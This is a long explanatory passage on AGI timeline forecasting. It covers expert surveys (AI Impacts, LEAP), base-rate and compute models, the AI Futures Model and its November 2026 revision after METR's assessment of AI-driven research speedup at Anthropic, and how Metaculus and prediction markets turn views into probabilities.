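Some statisticians prefer to average odds rather than probabilities, using the geometric mean (for two numbers, the square root of their product). Adamczewski gives an example with two forecasters, one at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent. The ordinary average is 5.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds is lower:

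√(0.01/0.99 × 0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.034, or a probability of about 3.2%

If the first forecaster says 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the ordinary average barely changes, at about 5 percent, while the geometric mean falls to 1 percent. The geometric mean is more sensitive to the tenfold difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, which is an advantage only if the forecaster has good grounds for such an extreme figure. It also fails when anyone answers exactly 0 or 100 percent, as many respondents did, because a single zero makes the result zero.

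Adamczewski roughly estimates that taking the ordinary average has about the same effect as raising every answer below 10 percent to 10 percent, lowering every answer above 90 percent to 90 percent, and then taking the geometric mean. He considers this extreme because the survey itself asked people for the dates at which their probability would reach 10 and 90 percent.

The curves fitted to individual answers also distort them. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98 percent. When the fit is this poor, the largest error is always at the 10 or 90 percent point. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a person's answers, and found that the combined forecast hardly changed. The fitting therefore matters when studying a single respondent, but has very little effect on the published dates.

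### The forecasts from 2016 to 2023

The combined forecasts for the first three surveys were as follows:

| Survey | Participants | 50 percent chance of HLMI | 50 percent chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were little more than a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those last two surveys. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. In the 2023 survey, the equivalent year for FAOL was 2037.

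Grace and colleagues tested the changes in both 50 percent dates among respondents who had named years, and found that they were too large to be due to chance. Still, the forecast for FAOL moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which suggests that researchers' views about the next century aren't firm.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to either name years or give probabilities throughout the survey. Both groups described the same kind of curve, so their answers should have matched on average.

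They did not. Respondents who named years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The median answers that Adamczewski extracted show the difference without any fitted curves:

| Event | Respondents named years | Respondents gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
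| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The wording had a similar effect on forecasts about ordinary jobs. The median respondent who gave probabilities saw a 50 percent chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. About 85 percent of respondents who named years expected a 50 percent chance by 2043 or earlier. Unfamiliarity with the idea of human-level AI is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the difference.

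One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90 percent implies that the event will almost certainly happen. Sceptics have to give a very distant date to resist this suggestion, but they can answer zero if asked for the probability by a fixed date. The fixed dates may also influence people, because ten years looks early in a list that runs to 40. AI Impacts has not tested either explanation.

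AI Impacts does not know which form of question gives the more accurate forecast, so it weights them equally. Its headline date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups that differed by 17 years, which is more than the 13-year shift that drew attention to the survey. The shift is easier to trust because AI Impacts used both forms in every survey. Even the longer of the two answers in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

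The odds format had a far larger effect in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with the public. In the AI Impacts surveys, both groups answered in percentages and most respondents were specialists, but the change of question format still doubled the estimated time to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

### Every task or every occupation

The 69-year gap between the dates for HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys, so it was not an accident of one sample.

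The 2023 survey's two forecasts, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, trouble readers because they give two answers to what looks like one question. People can cite whichever date fits their view of how near human-level AI is, but in practice they mostly cite the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the 2047 forecast, and one gave both.

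Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed several possibilities in an earlier preprint with the same title. Respondents may have understood tasks as mental work and occupations as including physical work. They may also have been thinking of adoption when they answered about occupations, despite the question's wording.

The questions asked before FAOL may also have led respondents to give later dates for it. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They most often named computer and mathematical work, the category that includes their own. Thinking about the hardest case may have made them more cautious about all occupations together.

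The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question did not. This can account for only part of the gap unless researchers are remarkably gloomy. Respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI within 40 years at 55 percent on average, and FAOL within 50 years at 25 percent. If the two events were really the same, and any disruption would prevent them, the chance of avoiding disruption would have to be:

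0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 0.45

Respondents would have to think there was about a 55 percent chance of a disruption that halted progress. The chance they assigned would actually have to be higher, because the FAOL question allowed ten more years.

Two other answers from the survey fit the earlier date better. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, which is closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support, because HLMI requires success in every area, including the slowest. AI Impacts also asked how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the median answer was 60 percent. This is hard to reconcile with a typical delay of 69 years between HLMI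 and machines that can merely do every occupation better than people.

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers, giving each wording equal weight. He also uses the median instead of the average. His combined forecast gives a 20 percent chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. The original HLMI curve reached 20 percent in 2031.

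This forecast is much later than the original HLMI result, but the reanalysis contains no new evidence that HLMI is further away. Most of the difference comes from including the FAOL answers. Using the median also makes the forecast later, because it reduces the influence of the minority who gave very early dates. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

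If many respondents misread one of the questions, combining the answers keeps half of the error, and hardly anyone may believe the resulting date. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion undefined because it changes so much with the wording. He replies that AI Impacts already merges answers from people who named years with answers from people who gave probabilities. A strict objection to merging would therefore rule out the 2047 date as well as the 2073 one.

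Adamczewski's more useful proposal is to publish the range of individual opinion alongside the combined forecast. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1 percent and another quarter gave more than 60 percent. The narrow band around the curve in AI Impacts' graph shows how precisely the survey measured the average, so it would shrink with a larger sample even if respondents disagreed just as much. He would also quote two points on the curve, such as 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103, instead of a single median year.

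### LEAP's forecast for AGI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, LEAP, whose experts include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. They answer new questions every month, and LEAP can put a question to the same people twice. AI Impacts invites a new set of recently published researchers for each survey, so a change in its results can come from different respondents as well as from changed minds.

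It did this with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, first asked in the summer of 2025. Panelists used a ten-point scale from the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered again in April and May 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants moved by no more than one point. The increase was small and gradual, unlike the jump in the AI Impacts forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

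In the same wave of questions, LEAP's eighth, experts gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive before then, their median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. These three dates describe how uncertain the forecast is, not how much the experts disagreed with one another. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

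The multiplication that gave an overall chance of about 40 percent by 2050 also works for the other two dates:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

All three results are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question need not have the median answer to the other. Suppose that a panel has three experts with these views:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
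|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Second | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40 percent, but the median expert's overall chance is 25 percent. The multiplication would be exact if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, with the person most confident that AGI will arrive also expecting it soonest. Real experts probably come close to this, since confidence in rapid progress should raise both answers, so 40 percent is a reasonable estimate. To get the correct figure, the institute would need to multiply each person's answers and then take the median.

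LEAP's median is 2050, but the overall chance of AGI in its forecast does not reach 50 percent until about 2057, if the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. That is ten years later than the 2047 that AI Impacts reported for HLMI, even though LEAP's experts answered two and a half years later and their definition leaves out physical work. The method may explain part of the difference, since AI Impacts assumed in its curves that HLMI will happen eventually, while LEAP let its panelists say that AGI might not arrive this century. LEAP also requires a product on the market and a vote to confirm it, which would add some delay.

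### A share of votes reported as a probability

An earlier LEAP question led to a dispute about what the panel had forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for the state of AI. The experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress when it first published the results in 2025.

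Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel, objected that this was a different claim. A forecast that 23 percent of people will choose a scenario is compatible with very different beliefs about how likely it is. One expert might be certain that the panel will split, with 23 percent choosing "rapid" and the rest choosing something slower. Another might see a 23 percent chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77 percent chance that nobody does. Both expect an average share of 23 percent:

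- First expert: 1 × 0.23 = 0.23
- Second expert: 0.23 × 1 + 0.77 × 0 = 0.23

But the first expert sees no chance that a majority will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23 percent chance. The figure gives the probability that a randomly picked panelist will choose the scenario.

The words "best match" also mean that a panelist has to choose the closest scenario even when none fits well. If AI in 2030 is slightly closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one, "rapid" is the correct choice, even though many of that scenario's achievements may not have happened. Choosing it is therefore a weaker claim than saying the scenario has come true. How the question divides up the future may also have affected the answers, since people tend to spread their probabilities across whatever options they see.

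The institute accepted the criticism and changed the wording in both the report and the post. The new version says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say that AI "most closely mirrors" a rapid scenario matching some of the claims. The number is the same, but readers can no longer mistake it for the probability that everything in the scenario will happen.

LEAP's later question on AGI avoids most of this problem. It also relies on a vote, but the forecast is the chance that more than half of the panel will agree. That is a single event, so the 80 percent is a genuine probability. A forecast for 2039 or 2050 is still about the panel's judgement, and panelists could disagree over whether a product meets the definition.

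### Choosing whom to ask

The choice of respondents can change a survey's results as much as the wording. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked staff at the AI company Anthropic and American adults the same questions. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with only 5 percent of American workers.

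The 91 percent is a share of people, not a probability, and the LEAP dispute shows why the difference matters. If everyone at the company gave the discovery a 60 percent chance, all of them might say they expected it, but their estimate would still be 60 percent.

Anthropic's staff may be right more often than the public because they work with the newest models every day. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, where they spend their time with colleagues who think the same and gain financially if the company succeeds. The survey cannot separate these influences. The comparison about jobs is also harder to interpret because writing software is much easier to automate than nursing or plumbing, so the two groups were partly describing different work.

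Sarma and colleagues raise the same concern about surveys of AI researchers, since optimists about a field are more likely to enter it. LEAP offers some check on this because its panel also includes economists and superforecasters, who have less of a stake in AI. The superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, so optimism among AI specialists does not seem to explain the panel's forecast.

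The groups agreed less closely on another LEAP question, about when an AI system would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Even a carefully chosen group of experts can disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 LEAP question on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or lower. A smaller panel that happened to include more people from one of these groups would have produced a very different headline figure.

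### The experts' 10 percent and a casual 10 percent

Suppose someone says, at the end of 2026, that there is a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030. That estimate is cautious compared with the 2023 forecast for HLMI, which reaches 10 percent in 2027 and 20 percent in 2031, but bold compared with the forecast for FAOL, which doesn't reach 10 percent until 2037.

LEAP's forecast is the closest of the three to the casual speaker's figure. An overall chance of 10 percent corresponds to 12.5 percent conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which is half of the 25 percent that LEAP's experts gave for 2039. If the experts' probability rises evenly from the date of the survey, it reaches 12.5 percent in 2032 or 2033, so the casual speaker is only slightly more optimistic than they are.

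The range is wider among individual researchers. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, and the median respondent who gave probabilities put that date at 2033. For FAOL, the years were 2063 and 2073. The wording alone moved a typical researcher's 10 percent year by as much as 45 years. A casual speaker who doesn't name the event could be agreeing with any of these dates.

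Musk's 10 percent for Grok 5 was a much bolder claim than the survey's 10 percent for HLMI by 2027. The survey's estimate covered systems from any developer, while Musk's covered a single model that its company then planned to release within months. His definition was easier to meet, since it included only what a person can do with a computer, and this may explain part of the difference. The researchers also answered two years before he did, and many may have raised their estimates by then.

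## How do forecasting methods arrive at a probability?

A survey records what researchers believe about AGI, but not how they reached their answers. Other forecasters explain their method, so readers can find the assumption that produces the number and see how changing it affects the result. Some start from how many years AI research has gone without producing AGI, some extend trends in computing power or test results, and some combine the forecasts and bets of many people.

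### Laplace's rule of succession

Nobody has yet built AGI by the stricter definitions, so its past frequency is zero, and using that frequency as the forecast would rule AGI out entirely. The 18th-century French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a nonzero probability even to events that have never happened.

Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, as one attempt. Every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*. Nobody knows what *p* is, so the rule starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. For a known *p*, the chance of *m* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*m*. The average over all possible values of *p* is:

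∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*m* d*p* = 1/(*m* + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of *m* + *n* failures in a row is 1/(*m* + *n* + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that another *n* years will pass without AGI, given that *m* years already have:

P(no AGI in the next *n* years) = (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1)

Seventy years have passed since 1956. For the next ten years, the chance of AGI is therefore:

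1 − 71/81 ≈ 0.12

This is close to the informal 10 percent, but the rule gives absurd answers for the early years of the field. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance within one year and a 91 percent chance within ten. These figures are so high because the rule treats all values of *p* as equally plausible, which makes the average chance of success on the first attempt one half.

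### Davidson's priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced that one half with a smaller number, 1/*N*. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He called his starting estimates "semi-informative" because the choice of *N* can draw on outside knowledge, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed, but not on how close AI seems to be to the goal. The chance of AGI within *n* years, after *m* years of failure, becomes:

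1 − (*N* + *m* − 1)/(*N* + *m* + *n* − 1)

Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. With *N* = 100, the chance of success in the next ten years is 1 − 169/179, or about 6 percent. Raising *N* from 2 to 100 has the same effect as adding 98 imaginary years of failure to the real 70.

Those extra years make the result less sensitive to the starting date. Someone might argue that serious attempts at AGI began only in 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests, which would leave 14 years of failure instead of 70. Laplace's rule then gives a 40 percent chance of AGI in the next ten years, more than three times the earlier figure, while Davidson's formula with *N* = 100 gives 8 percent.

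What counts as an attempt matters more. Davidson also considered counting researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years. Suppose the field is growing so fast that it will do as much research in the next ten years as in the previous 70. If 70 units of effort have failed so far and another 70 are coming, the formula with *N* = 100 gives:

1 − 169/239 ≈ 0.29

Changing only the unit raises the chance from 6 to 29 percent. Davidson defined AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His central estimate was about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent.

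Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide from a research group that tracks AI trends, describes the framework as a series of Bernoulli trials, which are repeated attempts that either succeed or fail. One commenter on the guide called the approach useless because AGI research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. The objection is fair if someone presents 6 percent as a measurement, but weaker if 6 percent is only a starting point, since any other starting point also needs an assumption about how hard AGI is.

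More seriously, the year-based formulas leave out recent progress. The only evidence they use is that AGI has not arrived, so Laplace's rule would give the same 12 percent even if the best computers of 2026 could only play draughts. Each year without AGI slightly lowers the estimate, however much AI improved that year.

A forecaster can add this evidence separately with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the starting odds by a measure of how strongly the evidence favours one outcome. Suppose recent progress is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within ten years as in a world where it does not. The starting probability of 5.6 percent, or odds of 0.059, then becomes:

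0.059 × 5 ≈ 0.30, or a probability of about 23%

The base rate supplies the 0.059 but not the five, which is where most of the disagreement lies.

### Cotra's 2020 model

Compute models estimate how much computing power AGI needs and predict that it will arrive when developers can afford that much. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who based their forecasts on the number of operations per second in a human brain. The predicted date depends heavily on the assumptions. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

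In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than just run one. Nobody knows the amount, so she gave a wide range and treated some amounts as more plausible than others. She then projected how much computing the largest training run could use in each future year, and allowed for better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing. If developers use ten times as much computing and their algorithms need only a third as much for a given result, their "effective compute" has grown 30-fold.

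The probability of arrival by a given year is the share of plausible compute requirements that effective compute will have reached by then. If 30 percent of those requirements lie below the amount available in 2040, the probability by 2040 is 30 percent. Cotra's median was 2050. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, so her date does not translate directly into one for AGI.

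Davidson later built the Full Takeoff Model, which added a feedback loop in which research speeds up as AI takes over more research tasks. With his original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and the same model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people. The group released the AI Futures Model that December. It extends trends in test results instead of comparing computers with brains, and it replaces "AGI" with several milestones:

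- **Automated Coder:** AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** AI that can do all of the company's AI research, making its human researchers obsolete.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as its closest equivalent to AGI.

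The calculation begins with a graph from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a set success rate, such as 80 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a system has a time horizon of two hours and the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon must double ten times. At one doubling every four months, that takes 40 months.

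The group then adjusts this projection. Growth in computing power and staff may slow down, which would delay the date, while AI's help with research would bring it forward. Each doubling may also take less time than the one before. The argument is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which could never happen if it kept doubling at a constant rate.

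This last assumption has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose 20 doublings remain and the next takes four months. At a constant rate, all 20 take 80 months, but if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, they take about 35 months.

The second stage, from the Automated Coder to the SAR, depends on "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding helps less and less, because researchers still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

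In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. How fast it improves depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median settings from December 2025, improvements in taste alone were not enough for a runaway acceleration, and each doubling of AI's contribution took 20 percent longer than the one before. But in 38 percent of the simulations, successive doublings got faster.

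The probabilities come from running the whole calculation many times. Each run draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as the horizon needed for an Automated Coder, from a range the forecaster has chosen. If a quarter of the runs reach a milestone before 2030, the model's probability of reaching it by then is 25 percent. This figure reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs, assuming the equations are right.

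The forecasters adjust the result by judgement because the equations may be wrong. With Lifland's settings, the equations gave a median date of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and was 90 percent confident that an Automated Coder would arrive by 2085.

### A simpler version with three inputs

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to prefer another starting point, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Its simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. That part has to grow from 1 to 19:

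log₂(19/1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. The current uplift is the hardest of the three numbers to measure. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in an internal survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound was 1.04, from a METR study, which would lengthen the wait to about 44 months. METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Staff at AI companies, however, probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

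The group also tried a third starting point, the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledged they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift estimates.

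### The November 2026 revision

Three months later, a new measurement overturned these forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

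Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the fastest version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. On this measure, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had put overall progress at only 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75 percent.

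The forecasters responded with several new calculations. In the most elaborate, they kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7 estimate and looked at what happened next. The other calculations extended a single trend.

| Calculation | Predicted date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulation runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
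| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |

After weighing these results, all the forecasters expected a SAR in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest AI progress of the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of a SAR before 2029.

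These probabilities are conditional on no government or company deliberately slowing AI down, although the group argues in the same post that someone urgently should do so.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress is more dramatic than it sounds. AI systems improve through both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each:

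rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labor × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate therefore takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find as research speeds up, and estimates about 10, though this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report.

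### How much the new forecast can bear

The revision depends heavily on one estimate of one company. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than other work.

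When a measurement contradicts a model, either could be wrong. Suppose the true chance of such a large acceleration was 4 percent before the investigation. Suppose also that a study like METR's would report one 80 percent of the time if it were real, and 10 percent of the time if it were not. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the acceleration is real:

(0.04 × 0.8)/(0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

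If the study would raise a false alarm only 2 percent of the time, the answer is about 63 percent. These error rates are invented, and outsiders cannot estimate the real ones while the best evidence is secret. Alternatively, the 4 percent itself may have been far too low. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The February 2027 date comes from the same equations, which is a reason for caution about it.

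The group had found serious errors before. Its original model for *AI 2027* did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could take over all coding. The AI Futures Project corrected these errors in December 2025 and revised other inputs. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder, an AI somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group said improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

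Forecasts based on METR's time-horizon graph depend on what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and Kokotajlo wondered whether that is one month or 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years at four months per doubling. The measurements also have technical flaws. The people who set the human times were more skilled on the longer tasks, and the method of fitting the curve can occasionally lower a system's score when it gets better at some tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That was one of several changes that moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

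In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the AI Futures Model had 33 adjustable inputs. The input that controls whether time-horizon doublings speed up could alone move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to settle that input's value.

Kwa built an alternative model with eight inputs. He assumed that people do whatever research tasks AI cannot, and that these tasks limit how fast research goes. If AI automates a fraction *f* of the work, people can concentrate on the rest, and labor speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 100. His median date for 99 percent automation was late 2032, and he expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before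 2036 unless progress stalled or someone slowed it down.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and described its inputs as educated guesses. He assumed that AI had automated between 25 and 50 percent of AI research by January 2026. Cotra's tenfold speedup for October would correspond to 90 percent automation in his formula, although he and Cotra define the speedup somewhat differently. Either automation advanced extremely quickly in nine months or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong. Testing the model on earlier years would not help much, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

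The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also accepts that the evidence points to earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at under 50 percent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He adds that small differences in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to stress-test influential AI forecasts as thoroughly as experts test climate and economic models.

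### How Metaculus pools forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. For a question about timing, each participant draws a curve showing how likely the event is at different dates. The site combines the curves into one, giving more weight to recent forecasts. It also records how accurate participants have been on closed questions.

Its main AGI question has nearly 2,000 responses. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 the combined forecast was a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier, though in 2020 the median had been 50 years away.

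To count as AGI, a single system must assemble a model car from the instructions, score highly on exam questions from many subjects, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it apart from a person.

A system that could do every office job would fail these criteria if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the car. 80,000 Hours points out that a system could also meet all four criteria and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of them tests long projects or original scientific ideas. The forecast date could therefore be later or earlier than the date at which AI can replace office workers.

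The probability also depends on who is forecasting. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a question with the same definition and gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record and a much stronger interest in AI, gave it about 28 percent by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so part of the difference reflects new evidence, and part probably reflects who the forecasters were. Metaculus also seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

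A good record of forecasting elections and wars may also be weak evidence that someone can forecast AGI. Forecasters learn from feedback, but they get none from a question that could stay open for decades, and they have little reason to update an old forecast on it.

### How a market price becomes a probability

On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40 percent expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and someone who thinks it is 20 percent expects to gain by selling. Their trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, so people read 30 cents as a probability of 30 percent. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

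At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an index combining Metaculus and Manifold questions that gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. Two months later, the median for the Metaculus question alone was 2033. Such an index mixes questions with different criteria, so its 50 percent is not the probability of any single event.

Prices become less reliable when a contract has a long time to run. Suppose the true chance of AGI within ten years is 2 percent, and the contract costs 20 cents. A trader who bets against AGI pays 80 cents and will almost certainly receive a dollar, but only in ten years. A savings account at 4 percent would turn the same 80 cents into $1.18. The bet is not worth making, so the price can stay at 20 cents even if every trader knows that it is much too high. The break-even price is:

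1 − 0.98/1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

A trader who bets only to make money therefore has no reason to bet against any price up to 34 cents. For a one-year bet, the limit is about 6 cents, which is three times the true chance. Exchanges can reduce this distortion by paying interest on traders' committed money. Without interest, a market price of 5 or 10 percent may mean little more than "unlikely".

Thin trading also lets one person move the price. Suppose the cheapest 200 contracts on offer cost 10 cents each and the next 300 cost 15 cents. One person can buy them all for $65, which raises the latest price from 10 to 15 cents. If few others are trading, a journalist could report this as a jump in the probability of AGI. In a busy market, other traders would have a reason to push a mistaken price back.

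The price of a contract on AGI can depend more on its resolution criteria than on the technology. A contract that pays if OpenAI announces AGI is partly a bet on the company's publicity. Greg Brockman's September remark about the AGI era might have started an argument over whether such a contract should pay. Traders would have to estimate how the exchange would rule, and a high price might reflect vague criteria more than confidence in AI.

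### Which figures can be compared

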